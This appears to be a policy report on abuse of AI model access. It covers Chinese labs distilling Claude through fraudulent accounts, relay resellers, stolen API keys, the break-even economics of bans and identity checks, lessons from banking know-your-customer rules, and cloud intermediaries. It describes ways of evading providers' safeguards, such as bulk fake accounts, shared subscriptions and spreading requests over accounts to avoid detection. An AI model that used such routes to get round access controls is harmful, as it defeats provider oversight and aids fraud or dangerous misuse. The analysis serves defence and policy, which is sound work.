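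The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had dismissed similar White House claims in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, so the public has no detailed answer to the evidence.

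American AI companies have a commercial interest in these accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic complained in its letter to the senators that distillation turned American investment into a "massive subsidy" for competitors, Lawfare reported. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, linked the dispute to whether Anthropic can defend its lead, which matters to potential investors. Google reported in February that it had disrupted attempts to use more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning. But it said such attacks mainly threaten developers and service providers and don't typically put average users at risk, according to The Hacker News.

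Other American companies objected to the campaign against distillation. In a July letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without permission. These companies have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that model developers need, and Meta used distillation to train a model it released in August. CyberScoop adds that the companies complaining of theft face lawsuits accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

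The safety argument for stopping distillation is that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If a laboratory publishes such a model, anyone can run it without an account. This is a serious reason to care about bulk copying, although the evidence would be more persuasive if independent researchers had repeated the experiments.

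Besides better detection and intelligence sharing, the agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. Unlike banned customers, they would not know to appeal. If the detector were as imprecise as the one in the earlier example of a million accounts, most of the affected customers would be honest.

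### Who buys from relays

Most people who use relays are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists rather than people building a rival to Claude, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). They usually paid one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage with a list price of one dollar, and discounts ranged from 70% to 90%. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to American models full-time, and that such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

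Some customers turn to relays because they can't keep an account of their own. People on Chinese social media often report that Anthropic has suspended their accounts without warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Large companies have also gained access unofficially. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Ant Financial had used Claude Code without authorisation.

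Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The forwarded requests included sensitive information, and Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers for training.

Relays also serve people with worse aims. One Chinese company used them to run more than 20 dating apps, where Claude posed as over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic says state-linked scientists doing dual-use biological research also routinely reach Claude through relays and other routes. A provider that closes a relay's accounts cuts off students as well as fraudsters.

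*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives the best available idea of the market's size. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data, and the count later rose above 80,000. One seller may run many servers, so the number of businesses may be lower. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down the market.

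Team Cymru could measure the relays' traffic but not read it. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. The company thought the volume could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't confirm distillation. The ratio may simply reflect programming, because a coding agent often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets a short reply, whereas a distiller wants long answers.

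### Where the discount comes from

Relays can charge less than the provider because they pay less than the list price for access, or nothing. Authorised resellers buy access under an agreement with the provider, but a relay may use accounts created in bulk to collect free credit, subscriptions shared among several customers, or stolen cards and keys. Sharing a subscription saves money because its price is flat. A heavy user of Anthropic's $200 monthly plan can consume far more than $200 worth of usage at Anthropic's per-request prices.

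Qian could not determine how much of the supply depends on stolen cards. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also lists free trials and stolen cards among the sources of resold access. The distinction matters because a provider can by itself end a free trial or change a subscription's limits, but it needs help from banks and victims to deal with stolen cards.

A relay may also make money from its customers' data. It can keep every prompt and answer, and records of a coding agent at work are good training material. Several Chinese developers said that relays offered cheap access only to attract customers and made their real profit by selling the records. Qian considered this unverified, but Anthropic reported in September that laboratories do buy such transcripts from relays, which makes the developers' claim more likely.

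Resellers can also save money by selling one model under another's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 academic papers, including 116 that peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted. They bought access to eight models from each of three services and asked questions designed to reveal which model was answering. Eleven of the 24 models failed the test. For example, the "GPT-5" sold by two services most resembled a small open model from China. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time.

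Differences in quality could be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, but only about 37% through the unofficial services. Three services can't represent the whole market, and a poor score alone doesn't prove that a seller has swapped the model. But the result suggests that counts of relays exaggerate how many buyers, including criminals, get the model they pay for.

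### Stolen keys and Microsoft's lawsuit

In January 2025 Microsoft made public a lawsuit against ten unnamed people. It accused them of stealing API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and of building a service that let others use the stolen access. People who used that service made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had discovered the activity in July 2024. It cancelled the access, and a federal court in Virginia allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

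Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but also interrupts the victim's own software until the victim installs a new key. Because the thief never goes through sign-up, a spending limit or an alert about unusual use may help more than a stricter sign-up process.

Microsoft's case was also legally simpler than a case about distillation, because stealing a customer's credentials is a familiar offence. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American AI companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit can reach the people who run a relay, which a ban can't, but it takes months and depends on finding defendants who may live in several countries.

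### What fake accounts cost

The price of a fake account shows how much of an obstacle a sign-up check is. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched an index that tracks the price of verifying a fake account by text message on hundreds of online platforms. Over a year, the average price was $4.93 with a Japanese phone number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one. The researchers linked high prices to expensive SIM cards and stricter rules for buying them.

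These prices are for passing one check, and an AI account may also require a payment card or an identity document. Prices also depend on demand, so a higher price doesn't always mean a stronger defence. The Cambridge researchers found that prices for fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose in countries about to hold national elections.

The best evidence on mass bans comes from Twitter. In a study published in 2013, Kurt Thomas, Damon McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000, roughly 4 cents each. They used what they learned to identify several million other accounts from the same sellers, and Twitter closed an estimated 95% of them, including many unused ones.

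The researchers then placed new orders, and 90% of the accounts they received immediately after the purge were already suspended. One seller told them that everybody's stock had gone. Two weeks later, only 54% of the accounts they bought were suspended on arrival.

If sellers still charged 4 cents an account, the purge raised the cost of a working account from a little over 4 cents to about 40. Two weeks later it had fallen to about 9 cents. The researchers concluded that Twitter would have to make registration more expensive and catch fake accounts as people created them. Sellers can replace the accounts they lose in a purge if registration is as cheap as before.

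### When resale pays

Companies' own technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese laboratories, according to an article in Just Security that calls for government action. A simple formula shows what the defences would have to achieve. A relay's break-even price, as a share of the list price, is

account cost ÷ list value of the usage before the ban

The formula applies when the relay pays for the account but not for each request, as with free credit, a flat-rate subscription or a stolen card. Suppose an account costs $4 and customers get through $200 worth of usage before the provider bans it. The relay breaks even at 4 ÷ 200, or 2% of the list price. These invented examples show what happens when the provider bans accounts faster or makes them harder to get:

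| Defence | Account cost | Usage before the ban | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bans | $4 | $200 | 2% |
| Fast bans | $4 | $20 | 20% |
| Slow bans, plus an identity check that costs $50 to pass | $54 | $200 | 27% |
| Slow bans, plus an identity check that costs $200 to pass | $204 | $200 | 102% |
| Fast bans, plus an identity check that costs $50 to pass | $54 | $20 | 270% |

At 102%, resale is no longer profitable, because a customer could buy from the provider for less. The last row shows why a provider should combine its defences. A $50 borrowed identity, about what sellers in Russia were asking, leaves resale profitable if bans are slow but gives it no chance of profit if they are fast.

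The identity check in the table is a far greater burden on a relay than on an honest customer, who already has a passport and needs only a few minutes. But even a few minutes can put people off. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

Free credit can let a relay resell model access below list price, depending on what phone verification costs. Qian reports that Anthropic gave new API accounts $5 of free credit. If the only cost were an American phone number at the Cambridge index's average price, a relay could break even by charging about 5% of the list price. With a Japanese number, it would have to charge about 99%. Ending the free credit would be simpler than refusing numbers from countries where they are cheap, which would also turn away honest people who live there.

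Outsiders can also use the formula to judge roughly how well enforcement works, which they can't do from a count of bans. If relays sell at 10% of the list price and pay $4 for an account, they need an average of at least $40 of usage per account, at list prices, to avoid a loss. If the provider then closes accounts sooner, the relays' price should rise. A provider could buy small amounts from relays every week and track the price, as the Cambridge researchers do with phone verification.

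Relays can still keep their prices low, however. If a relay can sell the usage records from the account that costs $204 and lasts for $200 of usage for $150, its break-even price falls from 102% to 27%. If it instead sends half of its customers' requests to a nearly free model, it can sell $400 worth of supposed Claude usage from the same account and break even at 51%. A low price may therefore mean that customers are losing privacy or getting lower-quality responses.

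Stolen keys don't fit the table well, because a thief may pay almost nothing for one and the victim has already passed any identity check. Only a quick response or a spending limit reduces a stolen key's value. People in countries where the provider doesn't sell have no official price to compare with, and some would pay more than the list price, so a smaller and more expensive market could survive even at 102%.

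### Bulk buyers and lone attackers

Expensive accounts are a much bigger problem for someone who needs thousands of them. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba would cost $100,000 at $4 each, or about a third of a cent for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. At $204 each they would cost $5.1 million, or about 18 cents an exchange, and the relays would have to buy more as Anthropic banned accounts. That might not stop a large laboratory. DeepSeek put the cost of training the model that made it famous at $5.6 million, which the US agencies say left out the cost of distilled data. But the higher price would give a laboratory a reason to collect fewer exchanges or produce more of its own training data.

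Someone who needs one account for one serious crime pays $204 once, or $1,020 for the five accounts in Redwood Research's example. A person preparing a mass killing or a million-dollar theft would probably consider either sum minor.

Relays make access even cheaper for the lone attacker, because they divide the cost of an account among many customers. Someone who needs $2 worth of answers doesn't have to buy a $204 account. At a break-even price of 102%, a relay could sell them those answers for $2.04, and the customer would never show the provider an identity document. The relay can also spread the customer's requests over several accounts and mix them with other people's, so the provider may never see the whole project under one name. If the provider bans an account for a dangerous request, the relay can replace the access the attacker loses.

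Driving relays out of business would therefore also help against lone attackers, because they would have to get their own accounts. In this example, their cost would rise from about $2 to $204, and the provider would have a separate history to judge for each account.

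## What customer checks in banking have achieved

Money launderers make criminal earnings look legitimate, for example by passing drug money off as a shop's sales. Like relays, they need accounts that appear to belong to someone else, and American law has required banks to help catch them for more than fifty years. The record of these "know your customer" rules gives some idea of what identity checks and monitoring can do when they are compulsory and well funded.

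### One customer's path through the rules

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the American rules, which began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. In a proposal to reform the rules, FinCEN (2026) lists four things every bank must have: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Congress added a duty to identify customers after the attacks of September 2001, and FinCEN added further customer checks in 2016. Most other countries follow similar standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body.

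Suppose a drug trafficker wants a bank account for Harbour Lane Imports, a shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business. He pays an acquaintance, Daniel, to pose as its owner.

The bank asks for the company's name, address, tax number and registration documents, all of which are genuine. It then asks who ultimately owns or controls the company (its "beneficial owners"). An American bank normally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. Daniel names himself and shows his passport. The bank can usually accept his answer unless it has a reason to doubt it.

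Congress had created a government register of company owners, which banks hoped to use in their checks (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting to it. A month later, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that FinCEN was also rewriting the banks' own duty to identify owners. The register would have been only a modest obstacle for the trafficker, since Daniel could have lied to the government too.

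Next the bank rates the customer's risk, which determines how much evidence it asks for and how closely it watches the account. Daniel says Harbour Lane will receive about $40,000 a month from furniture shops, and the bank records this as the expected activity.

In March, $300,000 in cash arrives at branches in three states and leaves the country within a day. The bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. Its monitoring software also raises an alert, and an analyst asks Daniel for invoices. If his explanation is unconvincing, the bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. Banks must do this for any transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that it involves crime, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose.

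A suspicious activity report goes into a database that investigators can search. It doesn't freeze the money or close the account, and the bank decides separately whether to keep the customer. The bank must keep most of its records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct the payments later. Government examiners check this work, and serious violations can lead to fines or prosecution. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that each year examiners had cited violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised.

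### How much criminal money the system stops

The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), is that authorities seize and freeze less than 1% of illicit money worldwide. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported the more precise figure as about 0.2%. According to UN News (2011), the office thought criminals might have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009.

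Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the share of criminal proceeds that authorities intercept even lower, at 0.1%. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend over $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

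Nobody knows any of these amounts well, but every plausible figure for the share intercepted is small. It is 0.9% if the authorities intercept $9 billion out of $1 trillion, and about 0.01% if they intercept $1 billion out of $9 trillion. Pol warned, in a passage reproduced in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data were "poorly validated" and the findings could not be definitive.

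A better objection to Pol is that the rules can hurt criminals without seizing their money. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that estimates of this kind leave out deterrence, including the cost of more complicated laundering. If the rules raised the fee that professional launderers charge from 5% to 8% of the money, for example, criminals would lose an extra 3%, thirty times the 0.1% lost to seizures.

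*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Laundering might be even cheaper without anti-money-laundering rules, so this doesn't prove that the rules achieve nothing. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), FATF's own assessments showed that countries with strong compliance did not necessarily have less illegal activity.

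### What investigators do with the reports

Nazzari and Reuter did find evidence that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises. The newest American figures, which FinCEN published in its review of fiscal year 2025, fit that conclusion:

| Measure | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.8 million |
| Currency transaction reports | 21.5 million |
| Searches of the database | Over 63.9 million |
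| New tax-agency criminal cases whose main subject appeared in a report | 88.6% |
| New tax-agency criminal cases that began with a report | 11.7% |
| FBI arrests of people linked to reports | 5,957 |

The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because people under investigation for financial crimes tend to have bank accounts and often handle a lot of cash. Many of them would appear in the database even if nobody found the reports useful. The 11.7% figure is better evidence that reports reveal crimes the authorities didn't already know about, but it covers only one agency.

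Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that reports of all kinds started only about 275 of the tax agency's investigations. This is slightly too low, because he appears to have counted only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. The figure should be about 308, which is 11.7% of his own estimate of 2,631 investigations. His complaint that FinCEN doesn't disclose how many FBI investigations began with a report is better founded.

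Police never look at most of the reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the currency reports that businesses filed from 2014 to 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, found that about 4% of 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 2017 led to any follow-up by law enforcement, though banks may not hear about every use of a report.

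Still, a system can be valuable to investigators even if they ignore nearly all the reports. If 1,000 investigations a year each relied on 20 suspicious activity reports, the police would have used only 0.4% of the year's 4.8 million reports. The unused reports are filed partly because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. They also leave the government holding financial information about millions of people it will never investigate. Anthony argues that the police should have to get a warrant for this information.

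The reports look more effective in British figures. The UK government found that suspicious activity reports had helped to deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending in 2023, or 36% of all the assets denied to them, though the police might have found some of that money without the reports. In 2024–25 businesses filed 866,616 reports, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). A British bank can also ask permission before it carries out a suspicious transaction, and officials take 2.8 days on average to decide. They used such requests to deny suspects a record £382.6 million in 2024–25.

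### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost vary even more than estimates of the benefit. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites an estimate of over $200 billion worldwide in 2023. Anthony uses an industry estimate of $59 billion a year for American financial institutions. But GAO examined 11 American banks and found that direct costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. American banks have operating expenses of very roughly $600 billion a year, so even 2% would be only $12 billion. GAO's sample was tiny and its figures omit indirect costs, while the $59 billion estimate comes from a company that sells compliance services.

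Much of the work goes into reports. In a survey of 15 large banks, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated that each suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours. If all 2.8 million reports that banks and credit unions filed in fiscal year 2025 took that long, the total would be about 60 million hours, or a year's work for about 30,000 people. Smaller banks with simpler cases probably need less time.

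### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to penalties of about $3.1 billion, Fortune (2024) reported, and regulators capped the assets it could hold. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) gives the government's account of the case.

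The law already required nearly everything TD Bank failed to do, and parts of its programme looked adequate on paper. But from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring. This included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main electronic payment network. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, although regulators and its own auditors kept raising concerns. Senior executives had ordered that the budget not rise from year to year.

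Better software would have helped little, because the system examined only 8% of transaction volume. If suspicious transactions were spread evenly, a system that recognised 90% of the suspicious ones it examined would have caught about 7% of the total.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. A manager at the bank wrote to a colleague about one of the schemes, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." One network processed over $470 million, depositing large amounts of cash in nominee accounts, which are held in other people's names, like Harbour Lane's. It gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 it laundered. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of cash cards, which people used to withdraw the money in Colombia.

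The bank let more than $5 billion pass through accounts after it had decided to close them. An AI company could make the same mistake if it banned a user on its website but left the user's API keys working.

TD failed mainly at monitoring, but the rules made it easier for the bank to look compliant. The existing programme rules contain no standard for effectiveness, according to FinCEN's (2026) summary of its 2026 proposal, which would introduce one. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that regulators also plan to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones. That would suit a case like TD's, provided examiners measure how much activity a bank monitors and what it catches.

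TD's failure was unusually large, but other banks have been caught too. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter, reports that nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines over money laundering. It adds that if the fines affected banks' share prices at all, the effect was positive. Banks profit from customers they are supposed to report, and so do AI companies, since a fraudster may also be a heavy user who pays the bill.

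### Too many reports and too few accounts

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer. This encourages defensive reporting, in which banks report weak suspicions to protect themselves. Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. In a 2011 paper, the economist Előd Takáts compared defensive reporting to crying wolf, because the volume of reports makes it harder for investigators to identify the serious cases.

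Paperwork made this worse because banks felt they had to justify each decision not to report. Mondaq describes 2025 guidance that told banks they don't have to document these decisions, and that a short statement is usually enough if they do. Banks also learn little about which reports were useful. *After FinCEN leak, banks want more help from regulators* quotes a complaint that the reports go into "a bit of a black hole". An AI company that reported dangerous users would also need feedback to learn which reports were useful.

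Banks can also protect themselves by refusing whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small money-transfer firm but would have to spend $30,000 to monitor it properly. The bank will want to close the account even if it thinks the firm is honest. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such firms in Britain, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order against the closure.

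Migrants are especially exposed because their ordinary payments resemble suspicious ones. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of suspected human smuggling. In 59% of their reports, money-transfer firms and similar businesses cited a relationship between sender and recipient that they couldn't verify. Payments along known migration routes were another common indicator. A builder in Texas who sends his wages to a cousin in Honduras may match both.

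Charities and religious groups have had similar trouble. Coda Story recounts that a bank told a mosque its collections after prayers could not possibly be so large, then declined the trustees' invitation to come and see. The trustees ended up hiding the cash in the mosque, where the bank could no longer monitor it. Countries can suffer too. Global Anticorruption Blog reports that South Sudan has had difficulty getting international finance because it can't meet FATF's standards.

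Customers who lose their accounts may never find out why. American law prohibits a bank from revealing that it has filed a suspicious activity report, because the subject might destroy evidence or threaten the person who reported them. Many banks have therefore said as little as possible. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified, in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, that a bank may discuss the transactions that worried it and tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal the report. The statement does not require banks to explain anything. AI companies generally have no similar law preventing them from explaining a ban.

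The checks are also weak against money mules, people who receive criminal money and pass it on for someone else, because the account holder is real and the documents are genuine. The same is true when someone opens an AI account with a borrowed identity. Some mules don't know the money is criminal. A student, for example, may believe that forwarding payments is a legitimate job. A bank may still catch a mule when large sums arrive and leave within hours.

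### Intermediaries, information sharing and lighter checks

Small banks often can't make payments in dollars themselves, so they hold an account at a larger bank in New York, an arrangement called correspondent banking. If a shopkeeper in Honduras pays an American supplier, the New York bank may process the payment without having met the shopkeeper. It checks the Honduran bank, including the quality of that bank's own controls, and can ask about particular payments, but it normally doesn't have to identify every customer behind the account.

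The New York bank therefore depends on the Honduran bank to check its own customers. If the foreign bank can't or won't, the New York bank or the US government can cut it off, which also cuts off its honest customers. In June 2025 FinCEN ordered American institutions to stop transferring money to or from two Mexican banks and a brokerage over suspected laundering. Cloud platforms that resell AI models raise the same question of who must check the final customer.

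Banks also need to share information, because a launderer may divide payments among several of them so that each sees only an unremarkable part. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects registered institutions from lawsuits when they voluntarily share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. One bank can ask another whether it has dealt with the same company, and either can then file a report.

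Institutions are using the protection more often. FinCEN (2025) counted 48,223 suspicious activity reports that mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2024, and the number rose by 36% to more than 65,480 the following year. That is still only about 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports. The number of registered institutions rose from about 6,100 to 7,200, but the number that mentioned sharing in a report stayed at about 1,690. So legal protection alone doesn't make most institutions share, which matters for similar arrangements among AI companies.

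Lighter checks for customers who can do little damage are also useful. In India, someone without the usual documents can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature. The balance can't exceed 50,000 rupees (under $600), and deposits and withdrawals are limited too. The lighter check lets poor people use a bank, while the limits make the account nearly useless to a major launderer.

The cap works because the harm from laundering depends largely on the amount of money. A few answers from an AI model can be enough to cause harm, so the closer equivalent is to give unverified users stricter filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for security work.

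### How far money resembles model access

A bank payment leaves records with both the sender's bank and the recipient's. If one bank misses a crime, the other may spot it, and an investigator can compare the two records years later. An answer from an AI model leaves a record only with the company that ran the model and perhaps on the user's computer.

Authorities can also sometimes get money back. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid-response programme. Its partners froze about half, $182.2 million, and returned $95.5 million to the victims. Speed matters because the thief is trying to move the money on, but a bank that acts a day late may still limit the loss. An AI company can't take back an answer that a user has already read, so it has to act before or during the misuse.

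AI companies also have far fewer legal duties to watch their customers. This was the position of the leading American providers in December 2026:

| | American bank | Leading American AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Federal or state examiners inspect its customer checks | The EU's AI Office supervises its most capable general models; no US federal agency routinely inspects its customer checks |
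| Duty to identify customers | Yes | No general duty |
| Duty to report suspicious customers | Yes, to FinCEN | Only for particular crimes, such as child sexual abuse material |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Yes, including major cyber incidents | Yes, under EU law and California's law on frontier AI |

The AI incident laws mainly cover harm that has occurred or dangerous model failures. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't collect reports on suspicious users the way FinCEN collects them on suspicious bank customers. American AI companies, like other American businesses, must also obey sanctions, so they can't serve people the government has blacklisted. But this only blocks people the government already knows about.

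Banks also get many chances to detect a criminal business, because it needs to move money repeatedly. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of detecting a laundering operation in any month. Over five years, its chance of detecting the operation at least once is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. At the same monthly rate, someone who needs an AI model for one month would have only a 2% chance of being detected. The comparison with banking is therefore closest for relays, large frauds and distillation, which need continued access.

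The comparison with banking may fit the sale of computing power for training models better than it fits access to finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes customer checks for buyers of large amounts of computing power, partly modelled on money-laundering controls. A big training run can take weeks and needs thousands of chips, so the supplier has time to notice it and can switch it off.

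AI companies have some advantages over banks. A bank sees a payment of $9,000 and perhaps a short description, whereas an AI company can read the request and refuse it within seconds. A launderer rejected by one American bank can try thousands of others, while only a few companies sell the most capable models. However, some abusers can use open models to avoid those companies' controls, much as criminals use cash to avoid banks.

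The best-supported benefit of the banking rules is that they provide evidence for investigations. AI companies could provide similar evidence if they keep verified names and conversations. Such records would help most against fraud rings and other groups that keep offending, and would do much less to stop someone who is planning a single attack and doesn't expect to survive it.

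## Access through cloud platforms and other intermediaries

Many people use Claude or GPT through another company's software, without having an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. The software sends their requests to the model, often through a cloud platform such as Amazon's. This puts the model's developer in much the same position as a New York bank that processes payments for a Honduran bank's customers. Compliance officers call finding out who an intermediary's customers are "know your customer's customer".

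### Who holds what

Suppose that Nadia, a self-employed lawyer, subscribes to contract-review software from an invented company called Briefwell. The software runs on Claude, which Briefwell buys through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers many developers' models on Amazon's own cloud. Each company would normally hold the following:

| | Knows the identity of | Is paid by | Text of requests | Can cut off |
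|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefwell | Nadia | Nadia | Sees everything and decides what to keep | Nadia |
| Amazon | Briefwell | Briefwell | Processes everything, and by default keeps it for 30 days with the strongest Claude models | Briefwell |
| Anthropic | Amazon, and Briefwell if it applies for special access | Amazon | Normally none | Briefwell's special access |

Anthropic knows the most about how people misuse Claude, but in this case it has neither Nadia's name nor her requests. Briefwell has both, but it makes contract software and may have no staff who can recognise a cyberattack.

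Switching to a different product can change who holds the text, even if Briefwell still pays Amazon. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor on Bedrock, which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the processor, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles billing and authentication. Users or roles in Amazon's access system hold the permission to use that product, and AWS notes that workspaces don't have separate user lists. Anthropic would then have the text, but Amazon would have much of the evidence about who sent it.

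Mixing users in one account also makes monitoring harder. Suppose Briefwell has 2,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, and ten of Nadia's are harmful. Those ten are 20% of her traffic but only 0.01% of Briefwell's. A monitor that sees only Briefwell's account has to find them among 100,000 requests, and even if it finds them, closing the account would cut off 1,999 innocent people.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that access to its more permissive models might come with limits, particularly on third-party platforms, where it "may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment, or the purpose". OpenAI gave the same warning about customers whose data it doesn't keep.

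### Security work through an intermediary

Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, a company that buys Claude through a cloud platform first links its cloud account to an Anthropic account. An administrator proves control of the cloud account, for example by running a command that Anthropic supplies. A company can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects. Anthropic then knows which verified organisation is behind each account number.

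A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service or product, and Anthropic's answer depends on how much control the clients would have. Take a security firm that checks a hospital's systems:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the hospital a finished report that they have reviewed. The hospital never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- With a constrained product, the hospital might start a scan itself and get back a list of flaws, but it still couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these products only for defensive work, and only if data retention is on.
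- An unconstrained product would let the hospital's staff write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

These rules reduce Anthropic's need to know who the hospital is, because a customer who can't steer the model can do less harm with it. Some platforms built on Claude give their customers a link to Anthropic's verification portal, where they can apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access in their own name.

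Anthropic still depends heavily on the firm's honesty. The application for a managed service names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. But if the firm's staff passed on a client's instructions and returned the model's answers, Anthropic might see nothing unusual. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval, but only if it finds out.

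By default, the programme requires people to review activity that automated systems flag, but Bedrock didn't support such reviews. In October 2026 Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that it had exempted from data retention. It had already agreed to serve these organisations without keeping the text that a reviewer would need, which explains why it admitted the customers who leave the least evidence. Other Bedrock customers had to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that doesn't involve review by Anthropic's staff.

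### Confidentiality and the missing record

Lawyers, hospitals and banks have duties of confidentiality, so many of them want zero data retention. With zero data retention, the provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones.

Even under "zero" data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep the text of a session its systems flag for up to two years. In principle it could use those results to keep a running suspicion score for each account, but the score would be only as reliable as the classifiers' judgement of single requests, which was poor in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

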